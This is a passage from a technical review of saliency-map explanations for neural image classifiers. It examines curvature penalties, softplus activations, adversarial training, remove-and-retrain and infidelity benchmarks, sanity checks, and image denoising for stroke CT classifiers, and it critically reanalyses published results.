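Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound for fully connected networks with $L$ layers. They bound the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the score, because the map cannot change by more than the largest norm of the Hessian times the distance between the images. For softplus units, the bound is

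$$\|\mathrm{Hessian}\| \le \frac{\beta}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{m}\|W_l\|^2 \prod_{l=m+1}^{L}\|W_l\|\Big),$$

where $\|W_l\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer $l$. With one layer, this is the earlier bound again. With ten layers of norm 2 and $\beta = 10$, it comes to about 5.2 million. The map itself can be up to 1,024 long, so two maps can never differ by more than 2,048, and the bound improves on that only if the image changes by less than 0.0004. Changing one colour value by one grey level is already a change of 0.004. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what to adjust during training than for guaranteeing anything about a particular map.

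Low curvature also helps with faithfulness. If the norm of the Hessian never exceeds $M$, the raw gradient predicts the effect of an image change of length $r$ with an error of at most $\tfrac{1}{2}Mr^2$. A smaller $M$ therefore keeps these predictions accurate for larger changes.

### Training for low curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues tried three ways to lower the bound. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduces the weight norms. Softplus units with a small $\beta$ reduce the curvature of the activations. The third method adds the squared norm of the Hessian at the training images to the training loss. Computing the whole Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so they estimate its norm with a random vector $v$ whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1:

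$$\|\mathrm{Hessian}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\big\|\nabla\big(v \cdot \nabla f(x)\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

To test the result, they trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and added Gaussian noise of 2.5% of the pixel range, about six grey levels, to the test images. Applying all three measures raised the correlation between the raw gradient maps of the clean and noisy images from 0.32 to 0.73. The correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Smaller gradients cannot explain the gain, because correlation ignores the overall size of the scores. But LRP on the ordinary network was still more stable than the raw gradient on the smoothed one, so by correlation, the choice of saliency method mattered more than the training.

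Moderate weight decay made the networks more accurate. They became less accurate when weight decay was very strong, $\beta$ was below 5, or the Hessian penalty was heavy, as one would expect if some of the curvature was useful.

The size of the Hessian also depends on the scale of the score. Dividing the score by ten divides the Hessian by ten but leaves the picture unchanged. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide the norm of the Hessian by the length of the gradient:

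$$C_f(x) = \frac{\|\nabla^2 f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\| + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a short step of length $r$, the map changes by at most about $r\,C_f(x)$ times its norm.

Their low-curvature networks use softplus shifted down by $\ln 2/\beta$, so that zero maps to zero. Without the shift, a stack of $n$ softplus functions maps zero to $\ln(n+1)/\beta$, which grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks. With the shift, the function approaches the straight line $s/2$ for input $s$ as $\beta$ shrinks. Each layer learns its own $\beta$, and the training loss penalises large $\beta$, so a layer stays nearly linear unless the task requires a sharper bend. The networks also limit how much each layer can stretch its input.

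The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The gradient penalty is an extra term in the loss that discourages large gradients.

| Training | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 271 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 70 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 70 | 77.3% | 160 |
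| Gradient penalty | 89 | 77.2% | 270 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 25 | 77.3% | 350 |
| Adversarial training | 64 | 77.0% | 500 |

Most of the curvature in the standard network was unnecessary for this task, since removing nine tenths of it barely reduced accuracy. The relative change in the gradient under random noise also fell by about a factor of ten.

These experiments are narrower than the table suggests. The strongest noise had a length of 0.1, which is about half a grey level per colour value if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Srinivas and colleagues also measured the gradient of the training loss rather than that of the class score. The loss has its own curvature, which depends on the network's confidence, so a map of the class score might not improve by the same factor. Their design covers convolutional and fully connected layers but not attention, so it does not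 apply to transformers.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) penalises the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures the function's sharpest bend in any direction. For users who cannot retrain, it proposes averaging gradients over uniform noise. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) trains the network to widen the gaps between the scores of different features, with or without a penalty on the Hessian. If two pixels score 0.5 and 0.3 and each score can move by at most 0.05, their order cannot change, however sharply the function bends. However, this training changes how strongly the network depends on each feature, so the clear ranking comes partly from the penalty rather than the task.

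### Softened ReLUs and the explanation gap

The softened ReLU that Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues used in the experiments described earlier is softplus. Their main comparison is between two convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with softplus at $\beta = 0.9$. They measure graininess by expected frequency, introduced earlier:

$$\mathrm{EF}(e) = \int \omega\, S_e(\omega)\, d\omega$$

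$S_e(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency $\omega$, averaged over all directions. Before it is computed, each score is replaced with its rank in the map so that a few extreme scores cannot dominate. A small amount of fine detail can still raise the expected frequency considerably. If 90% of a map's power is in patterns that repeat twice across the image and 10% is in patterns that repeat 50 times, the expected frequency is 6.8 repeats, compared with 2 without the fine patterns.

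They also want to know how far each explanation method departs from the network. Their starting point is that a method such as SmoothGrad displays the gradient of a substitute function $\tilde f$ instead of $f$. They define the explanation gap as the total squared difference between the two gradients:

$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\|^2\, dx$$

Because $\tilde f$ is often unavailable, they report the change in expected frequency, $|\mathrm{EF}(\nabla f) - \mathrm{EF}(e)|$, as a proxy. The table gives both quantities in units of $10^{-4}$, averaged over 1,000 images.

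| Method | ReLU network: expected frequency | Gap | Softened network: expected frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The raw map of the softened network is smoother than the SmoothGrad map of the ReLU network, and applying SmoothGrad to it makes it only slightly smoother. This is good evidence that the activation function affects graininess.

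The zero gap is weaker evidence because the definition compares the raw gradient with itself, so every network's raw gradient has a gap of zero. The table does not compare the softened network's gradients with the ReLU network's, and someone who wanted to explain the ReLU network would need that comparison.

The proxy compares only the amount of fine detail, so it can be zero when the real gap is large. Suppose a faulty program reverses the sign of every score, so that evidence for a class looks like evidence against it. This doesn't change the power spectrum or the expected frequency, so the proxy is zero. Yet the squared difference between the two maps is four times the squared length of the gradient, four times what it would be for a blank map. Integrated Gradients is a real example. It multiplies by pixel values and averages over a path from a baseline image, yet its proxy gap is only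 0.007.

Mehrpanah and colleagues justify the proxy with a scaling argument. For an idealised kernel, the gap and the change in expected frequency grow or shrink at the same rate when the kernel becomes very wide or very narrow. But this does not guarantee that the proxy is a good measure for a given map.

The zero for Guided Backpropagation on the softened network probably means the method did nothing. Guided Backpropagation changes how gradients pass back through ReLU units, and the Captum implementation the researchers used modifies only those units. The softened network has softplus units instead, so Captum returns the raw gradient. The published figures fit this explanation. Guided Backpropagation left the expected frequency unchanged on the softened network and on a pretrained transformer with GELU units (0.222 before and after), but changed it on the ReLU network and on a ResNet50,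 which also uses ReLU.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe applying the method to other activation functions by blocking negative gradients at every unit. On their smoothed softplus network, its maps had a correlation of 0.94 under noise, compared with 0.73 for the raw gradient, so the two kinds of map clearly differed.

The published Guided Backpropagation gaps for two transformers trained on Imagenette seem to contradict this, but they were almost certainly swapped. The table lists a gap of 0.000 with ReLU and 0.014 with GELU, while the expected frequencies in the same table imply 0.014 with ReLU (0.239 to 0.253) and 0.001 with GELU (0.248 to 0.247).

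The networks in the main comparison were also poor classifiers. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training on Imagenette at 60% validation accuracy because ReLU networks train more easily and would otherwise have reached higher accuracy than the others. This made the comparison fairer, but left the networks too inaccurate for practical use. When they trained the networks for about 200 passes through the data instead, sharper activations still produced grainier maps, but the trend was less clear and the softer networks were less accurate. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images, another possible way to smooth a network, had a negligible effect on fine detail.

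### Adversarial training and sparse maps

Adversarial training makes a network smoother indirectly. At each step, the program searches for a small change to the image that raises the loss as much as possible, then trains the network on the changed image. If the change $\delta$ can alter each colour value by at most $\epsilon$ and the loss has gradient $g$, then approximately

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon}\ \mathrm{loss}(x + \delta) \approx \mathrm{loss}(x) + \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

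The worst change moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so the added term penalises the sum of the absolute gradients. Such penalties tend to set many entries to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses this argument to explain why adversarially trained networks have sparse maps. It also finds that the maps approach a sparse map as $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero, although training with $\epsilon = 0$ gives a noisy one.

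A linear model shows how an arbitrarily small penalty can have a large effect. Suppose that pixel 2 is always half as bright as pixel 1, and the target equals the brightness of pixel 1. Any weights with $w_1 + w_2/2 = 1$ fit the data perfectly. Without the penalty, gradient descent from zero finds the weights 0.8 and 0.4. The weights 1 and 0 have the smallest sum of absolute values, so even a tiny penalty on that sum favours them over the other perfect fits. Both models give the same output for every image in the data, and both raw gradient maps are correct. The second map is sparser because the second model uses only pixel 1.

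Bhusal and colleagues compared natural training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra filter inside the network. The filter works on the feature maps $A$ after the first block of layers:

$$A_{\mathrm{new}} = A + \mathrm{Mix}\big(\mathrm{Blur}(A)\big)$$

Blur applies a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter to each feature map, and Mix combines the blurred maps using learned weights. The block adds the result to the original $A$, so the fine detail remains. If Mix multiplies by 1, coarse patterns double in strength relative to the finest ones, but if it multiplies by −1, they cancel and the block sharpens the feature maps. The design therefore does not guarantee smoother feature maps, although the examples that Bhusal and colleagues show do look smoother.

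The table gives the results for raw gradient maps in the order natural, adversarial, adversarial with filter. The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 when all pixels have the same absolute score and close to 1 when a single pixel has the entire score. Relative output stability (ROS) is lower for more stable maps.

| Measure | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.9%, 79.9%, 80.3% | 90.9%, 80.5%, 80.8% | 96.3%, 70.8%, 66.6% |
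| Accuracy under attack | 9.5%, 67.7%, 66.8% | 4.8%, 54.3%, 53.9% | 1.6%, 12.2%, 13.5% |
| Gini index | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 |
| ROS | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 |

The loss of accuracy is large. On Imagenette, the network with the filter makes nine times as many errors as the naturally trained one, its accuracy under attack is barely above the 10% expected from guessing, and its maps are hardly sparser. The training attack on Imagenette could change each colour value by only one grey level, compared with about 25 on the other two datasets. Training against this weak attack lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points and gave almost no protection, which suggests that the training run went badly. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, a different and also weak form of adversarial training lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point,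 so the loss depends heavily on the training recipe.

Adversarial training raised the structural similarity between the maps of clean and noisy images, possibly in part because sparser maps score higher. The filter raised it further, with the largest gain on Imagenette. Sparsity barely changed there, so that gain probably has another cause.

### A filter effect no larger than the noise

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the filter restores the output stability that adversarial training loses. In their main results, the filter improves ROS in all six comparisons (two saliency methods on three datasets), but ROS is never better than with natural training, and the improvement for raw gradients on CIFAR-10 is only 0.01. When they placed the filter block after the second or third group of layers, ROS was 0.23 or 0.24 above the level for natural training, slightly worse than the 0.22 for adversarial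 training without the filter.

Another of their experiments suggests how much of this is chance. They replaced the Gaussian filter with a mean filter, which weights all nine cells equally. Their program sets the Gaussian's width from the image's width. For an image 32 pixels wide, the standard deviation is 5.15 pixels, so the corner cells of a 3 × 3 window get 96% of the centre's weight. For larger images, the weights are even closer to equal. The two filters are therefore practically the same, and results should differ only because of randomness in training.

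On Imagenette, ROS for raw gradients was 2.77 with the Gaussian filter and 2.52 with the nearly identical mean filter. That difference of 0.25 is larger than the 0.11 improvement from adding the Gaussian filter to adversarial training. The same was true in five of the six comparisons, all except raw gradients on Fashion-MNIST: the two filters differed by more than the improvement attributed to the Gaussian one. Without repeated training runs, the filter's effect on ROS can't be distinguished from seed noise.

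The ROAD score is the average drop in a network's performance as the highest-scoring pixels are removed. For raw gradients on Imagenette, the filter raised the score from 0.13 to 0.19, and on the other two datasets the three networks stayed within 0.04 of one another. These scores are hard to compare because each comes from a different network, and a network that depends on few pixels loses accuracy faster when those pixels are removed. A higher score can therefore come from a better map or a more fragile network. Measuring how much each network's performance drops when random pixels are removed would help separate the two.

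### What 65 students preferred

Bhusal and colleagues also showed raw gradient maps from the three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student saw maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without knowing which network had produced them. They rated on a five-point scale whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

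| | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Most of the improvement in the ratings came from adversarial training. The filter added 0.34 points for information and 0.06 for trust, although students clearly preferred the filtered maps when they saw the maps side by side. Some students wrote that maps from the adversarially trained network "miss structure around the object". The maps may still be accurate, because the network may not use that structure, as in the two-pixel example.

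The students could not check whether a map accurately described its network, so their ratings reflect how convincing the map looked. They also trusted the classifications of the adversarially trained networks more, although those networks misclassified about twice as many ordinary test images. A better test would be to have people use the maps for a task with a known answer, such as predicting which images the network will get wrong.

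### When retraining is legitimate

A developer who has not yet deployed a classifier can choose a smoother one. The raw gradient map then describes the deployed network, and there is no noise scale or cut-off to choose afterwards. On CIFAR-100, the smoother network was almost as accurate, so this approach is worth trying before smoothing the map. On tasks that depend on fine texture, the smoothness penalty may remove variation needed for classification, and overall accuracy can hide this if only a few classes depend on texture.

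Retraining does not help an investigator who needs to know why an existing classifier mislabelled a scan. The new network may not make the same mistake. On Imagenette, a network with 96.3% accuracy and one with 66.6% must disagree on at least 29.7% of the images. Even if both networks gave the scan the same label, they might use different pixels, as the two linear models above do despite agreeing on every image.

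In earlier work, Dombrowski and co-authors replaced ReLU with softplus only while computing the map. This compromise keeps the trained weights and leaves the deployed classifier unchanged, but the map comes from a substitute network, just as a SmoothGrad map comes from a blurred model. The user should check that the substitute gives nearly the same scores as the original, both for the image in question and for slightly changed copies of it.

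A researcher who uses a classifier only to study the data can more freely replace it with a smooth network, if that network predicts about as well. But the smooth network is still only one of many that training could have produced. In the earlier seed experiments, replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function did not make the maps of different networks agree, so the researcher would still need to average over several networks.

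## Whether smoothed maps describe the model better

A smoothed map is cleaner and usually more stable than the raw one, but neither property means it describes the network more accurately. Researchers have tested accuracy by removing pixels, by predicting the effect of fixed changes to the image, and by replacing the network's weights with random ones. The results conflict, partly because the tests give better scores to maps of a certain shape or sign.

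### Removing pixels and retraining

An early large test of smoothing used ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test described earlier. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, computed maps for all images in ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101. They replaced the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of pixels with the average colour, then trained new ResNet-50 networks on the altered images, five for each setting. For comparison, they also removed pixels using two rankings that don't depend on the network, one random and one from a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector.

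The table gives the new networks' accuracy in percent. On intact images, accuracy was 66.7% for Birdsnap and 84.5% for Food-101. SmoothGrad and its variants averaged over 15 noisy copies of each image.

| Ranking of pixels | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept | Food-101, top 90% removed | Food-101, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 37.2 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
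| Sobel filter | 44.3 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| Raw gradient | 56.1 | 57.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 64.6 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 55.3 | 8.3 | 73.1 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 55.0 | 15.7 | 74.2 |

A map scores better if removing the pixels it ranks highest lowers accuracy more. By this measure, SmoothGrad did worse than both the raw gradient and random removal, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than both. On ImageNet, removing 90% of pixels lowered accuracy to 11.1% with SmoothGrad-Squared's ranking and 10.4% with VarGrad's, compared with 63.5% for random removal.

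In the version of the test that keeps only the top-ranked pixels, higher accuracy is better, and SmoothGrad beats its squared variants. Hooker and colleagues gave this version less weight because it separates the methods less clearly, but it may explain why SmoothGrad did so badly in the main test. They ranked pixels by signed score, so removing the top 90% left the pixels with the most negative scores. On Birdsnap, networks trained on either the most negative or the most positive pixels were almost as accurate as networks trained on intact images. Pixels with large scores of either sign seem to be useful, but a signed ranking removes the negative ones last. The positions of the remaining pixels may also have revealed the label, because a gradient map depends on the class it explains.

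Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a single raw gradient map, which removes the sign, moved it from worse than random to slightly better than random. They did not report results for squaring a SmoothGrad map after averaging, so their results do not show that averaging makes a map less accurate.

ROAR also differs from a test of faithfulness, as the small experiment that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining shows. They generated examples with 16 features:

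$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10}$$

The label is positive if $z > 0$. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features contain information about the label. The random number $\eta$ adds shared noise to all 16 features. Hooker and colleagues removed the twelve uninformative features first, which should be the worst possible ranking. Accuracy held until all twelve were gone when they retrained the model, but fell quickly when they didn't. They took this as evidence that a test without retraining is misleading.

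However, the fitted linear model does use the twelve features, because they reveal $\eta$, which it can then subtract from the four informative features. Removing them damages this model, although a new model can work without them. ROAR is therefore better suited to finding where the information in the data is than to debugging one network.

The best ROAR score on Birdsnap, a drop in accuracy to 5.2%, came from applying VarGrad or SmoothGrad-Squared to Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely change when random weights replace the learned ones, so a map can score well on ROAR without depending much on the model.

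The insertion and deletion scores of Muzellec and colleagues, given earlier, only partly match the ROAR results. The squared methods again did well on a ResNet50 but not on ConvNeXt, and SmoothGrad beat the raw gradient on both models.

### Pinholes and large holes

Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. This difference can affect the score even if the maps are equally accurate. Suppose a network relies equally on every pixel of a dog. Any map that ranks those pixels first is then correct, whatever order it puts them in. If one map orders them randomly and another orders them from left to right, removing half of them leaves small holes all over the dog in the first case and only the right half of the dog in the second.

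Scattered missing pixels are easy to fill in from their neighbours. Removing half the pixels of a 224 × 224 image at random leaves 99.6% of the missing pixels with at least one intact neighbour, compared with only 2.5% if the missing half is one large square. Randomly removing half the pixels lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 76.7% to 69.1%, because the retrained networks could learn to work around the gaps. ROAD's infilling largely restores an image of a dog when the missing pixels are scattered, but not when half the image is missing as a single block.

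*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that its method, InputIBA, did slightly worse than Grad-CAM in a ROAR test on CIFAR-10. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM had an advantage because its maps are smooth. When they smoothed the InputIBA maps, the two methods performed about equally well.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, make the general argument. Let $T$ be a fixed operation, such as a blur, that uses neither the model nor the data. By the data processing inequality, applying $T$ to a map $M$ cannot increase the information $I$ that the map contains about the model $f$:

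$$I\big(f;\, T(M)\big) \le I(f;\, M)$$

Yet such operations often improve ROAR scores. In experiments on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (birds), blurrier maps consistently scored better, and the same pattern appeared with ROAD. A better score therefore doesn't prove that a map contains more information about the model.

Blurring can still make a map more accurate without violating the inequality. The average of ten thermometer readings contains no more information than the readings themselves, but it is usually closer to the true temperature than any one of them. Similarly, if the correct map varies slowly and the computed map has independent errors at each pixel, blurring the computed map brings it closer to the correct one. An improved ROAR score could come from a more accurate map, a more favourable shape of hole, or both.

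Applying the same blur to a map that does not depend on the network, such as the Sobel map, would help separate these explanations. If its score rises as much as the gradient map's, the shape of the holes probably explains the gain. In tests without retraining, the bias can also favor speckled maps, because pinholes disrupt the predictions of a network that was not trained on them. In the control experiment by Muzellec and colleagues, random speckled maps scored better than random blobs.

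*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) trains a mask generator together with the classifier. It fills the hidden parts of each image with random noise that has the image's own mean and standard deviation. The classifier becomes used to masked images, which reduces the problem of unfamiliar images. The training also makes the masks smooth by penalising differences between neighbouring mask values. The paper measures faithfulness by insertion and deletion, but comparing these masks with rougher maps on those measures would still partly compare their shapes.

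### When smoothing lowers infidelity

In an infidelity test, the researcher makes the same changes to the image whichever map is under test, so the map does not determine the shape of the holes. Yeh and colleagues used this measure to find out whether smoothing can make a map more accurate as well as more stable. A constant map is perfectly stable but useless, as noted earlier, yet a map that changes much faster than the model's behaviour has to be wrong somewhere, at least for large changes. Their example is a function of two inputs, where $n$ is $|a - b|$ rounded down to a whole number:

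$$f(a,b) = \begin{cases} \max(a,b) - n/2 & \text{if } n \text{ is even} \\ \min(a,b) + (n+1)/2 & \text{if } n \text{ is odd} \end{cases}$$

The gradient is (1, 0) at (20, 11.9), which makes $b$ seem irrelevant, but (0, 1) at the nearby point (20, 12.1), which makes $a$ seem irrelevant. Raising $b$ by 4 increases the output by 2 from either point, but the gradients predict increases of 0 and 4 respectively. The gradient averaged over a wide neighbourhood is about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts an increase of 2.

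Their theorem states when this kind of averaging helps. If $\Phi_k$ is the smoothed version of a map $\Phi$, then

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_k, f, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, z)\big],$$

where $z$ ranges over the noisy copies of $x$. Both constants depend on the errors one would make by using the maps of the noisy copies to predict the model's response at $x$. $C_1$ is small if the response itself differs little between $x$ and its copies compared with these errors. $C_2$ is small if the errors have different signs and cancel. In the example, the response to raising $b$ is the same from both points and the errors are −2 and 2, so both constants are zero for that change. With $C_1 = 0.01$ and $C_2 = 0.5$, the factor in front is 0.625.

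The published condition, $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt2$, is too weak. The factor makes sense only if $C_1$ is below 1/4, since above that the denominator is negative and the bound would require a negative squared error. The theorem also compares the smoothed map's infidelity with the average infidelity of the raw maps around the image, not with the infidelity of the image's own raw map. Yeh and colleagues say the last two are usually very close, but they may differ where the gradient varies quickly.

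They averaged over 200 copies with uniform noise of up to 0.2 per pixel. The first row of the table shows results for changing a handwritten MNIST digit to a noisy black image. The other rows show results for removing random squares, using the gradient multiplied by the pixel values. The last column gives the infidelity of a map that Yeh and colleagues optimised for the test.

| Data and change | Max-sensitivity, raw → smoothed | Infidelity, raw → smoothed | Infidelity of optimised map |
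|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noisy black image | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 | 0.51 |
| MNIST, squares | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, squares | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 | 2.27 |
| ImageNet, squares | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.04 |

Yeh and colleagues write that smoothing improved both measures for every method and dataset. No result got worse, but two were ties, one for max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10 and one for Guided Backpropagation's infidelity on ImageNet. The researchers rescaled every map before measuring, so the gains do not come from smaller values in the maps.

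The size of the improvement varies a lot. In the first row, smoothing closed 63% of the gap between the raw and the optimised map. On ImageNet it closed about 5%, and with only 50 images per test, a difference of 0.01 could be due to chance. Smoothing also helped little when the network was already smooth. It lowered the gradient's infidelity from 2.42 to 1.88 on an ordinary MNIST network, but only from 0.36 to 0.35 on an adversarially trained one.

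### Distance from the raw map and error about the model

These results can be consistent with the finding that smoothing reduces fidelity. Ye and Farnia measure the distance from the raw map, while Yeh and colleagues measure how well a map predicts the model's output. Smoothing can increase that distance and still improve the predictions.

For Gaussian changes of scale $s$, the relationship is exact. As explained earlier, the map with the lowest infidelity, $\Phi^*$, is then the exact SmoothGrad map with $\sigma = s$. Because infidelity is a squared error, any other map $\Phi$ has

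$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathrm{INFD}(\Phi^*) + s^2\,\|\Phi - \Phi^*\|^2.$$

The extra infidelity depends only on the distance from $\Phi^*$. The next table shows both distances at $x = 0$ for the earlier function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(500x)$, with changes of scale $s = 0.002$.

| $\sigma$ | Smoothed slope | Distance from raw slope | Distance from best slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.97 |
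| 0.001 | 5.41 | 0.59 | 1.38 |
| 0.002 | 4.03 | 1.97 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 1.22 | 4.78 | 2.81 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 3.03 |

The distance from the raw slope keeps growing, while the distance from the best slope falls to zero and then rises. With $\sigma = 0.005$, the smoothed slope predicts these changes worse than the raw one. Yeh and colleagues saw a similar pattern on MNIST. As they increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0, infidelity first fell and then gradually rose, but max-sensitivity kept falling, so choosing the radius by stability alone would have led to too much smoothing.

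Lower infidelity may also make little difference to the user. In the experiment with pictures and captions described earlier, SmoothGrad lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people gave only one more correct answer out of 32 than with the raw gradient.

### Random weights and images with two objects

SmoothGrad passes the basic check that a map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, both raw gradient maps and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when the network was trained on shuffled labels. This shows that SmoothGrad does more than redraw the image, but not that it describes the network better than the raw gradient does.

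The weight randomisation test gives no clear ranking either, because the result depends on how one treats the sign of the scores. When Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of a ResNet-50, SmoothGrad lowered the rank correlation between the old and new maps from 0.17 to 0.10 with signed scores, which counts as an improvement, but raised it from 0.57 to 0.62 with absolute values.

Sign matters for other methods too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* randomised several blocks of an Inception v3 network and found that the outline of a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps. The rank correlation between these maps and the originals had dropped to about zero when signs were kept, but remained high for absolute values. Both methods multiply by pixel values, which copies the structure of the photograph into the map regardless of the weights.

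*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* suggests that randomising the weights also makes the network's function less smooth, which would add noise to its gradients. The size of this effect depends on how the researcher draws the random weights. Raw gradient maps may then change a lot because they become noisier, whereas smoothed maps look less sensitive to the weights because smoothing removes some of the added noise. This adds to Binder and colleagues' concern that the test favours noisy maps.

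*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) changes the task instead of only the weights. Its images contain two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape. One network learns to name the digit and another the shape, so researchers know roughly where each map should be bright. Raw gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation passes this version of the sanity check but fails the original. Most photographs show a single main object, and a map that highlights it looks plausible for almost any network.

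Tasks of this kind test smoothing better than a comparison with random weights does, because blurring alone cannot move the highlights from the wrong object to the right one. The mosaic test of Wróbel and colleagues is similar, and SmoothGrad barely improved the results on it. However, these tests only check which object a map highlights, not whether the details within that object are right.

### Denoising the scan instead of the map

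A different approach is to remove noise from the image before the network processes it. Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026), in *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, tested this on CT scans of stroke patients. They added artificial noise to 809 image slices from ten patients, 242 of which showed a lesion (tissue affected by the stroke), and compared two pathways:

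- The direct pathway gives the noisy slice to a ResNet-18 classifier.
- The denoising pathway first cleans the slice with a U-Net, a network that produces a corrected image, and then gives the result to the same ResNet-18.

They computed a Grad-CAM map for each slice with a lesion and used the Dice score to compare the top 10% of the map's pixels with the marked lesion. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Average precision measures how well the classifier ranks slices with lesions above the others, and a random order would score about 0.30. Higher noise settings mean less noise.

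| Noise setting | Average precision, direct → denoised | Dice score, direct → denoised | Map's peak inside the lesion, direct → denoised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.694 → 0.788 | 0.150 → 0.078 | 4% → 14% |
| 5 | 0.887 → 0.797 | 0.156 → 0.070 | 19% → 22% |
| 10 | 0.897 → 0.583 | 0.129 → 0.010 | 24% → 2% |
| 20 | 0.901 → 0.520 | 0.123 → 0.007 | 26% → 1% |
| 40 | 0.881 → 0.509 | 0.107 → 0.008 | 28% → 2% |

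Denoising lowered the overlap with the lesion mask at every setting, but this does not mean that Grad-CAM became less faithful, because the mask marks what a good classifier should respond to and this classifier may have responded to something else. From setting 10 upwards, the classifier also became much worse at finding lesions, so a map that highlights other areas may correctly show that the classifier had stopped using the lesion. The measures of overlap also gave conflicting results at the two noisiest settings, where the Dice score fell but the map's peak landed inside the lesion more often.

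Cleaner images did not improve this classifier's performance. Its average precision was lowest at setting 40, even though the denoised slices were almost identical to the original scans (structural similarity 0.987). The classifier may have adapted to noisy images during training. On scans from another dataset, the direct pathway ranked clean slices no better than chance (0.32) but did better after the researchers added noise (0.49 to 0.58). This explanation is a guess because the classifier's training records are unavailable. The training data may even have included the test patients.

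Ghosal and colleagues then trained new networks from scratch. Average precision across the noise settings was 0.861 for direct classification, 0.840 when they trained a denoiser and a classifier together, and 0.856 when they also penalised errors at lesion edges. All the confidence intervals for the differences included zero. Once the classifier was trained on the denoiser's output, the large loss disappeared, but denoising still brought no measurable benefit.

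## Noise in probe readings and averaging over tokens

A noisy saliency map looks speckled, but a linear probe returns a single score, which doesn't show how much of it is noise. On a language model, the probe returns one score for every token (a word or part of a word), so the user has to combine hundreds or thousands of scores into one reading for the text. The noise in that reading depends on the probe's weights, the rule for combining the scores, and where in the text the signal lies.

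### How activation noise reaches the score

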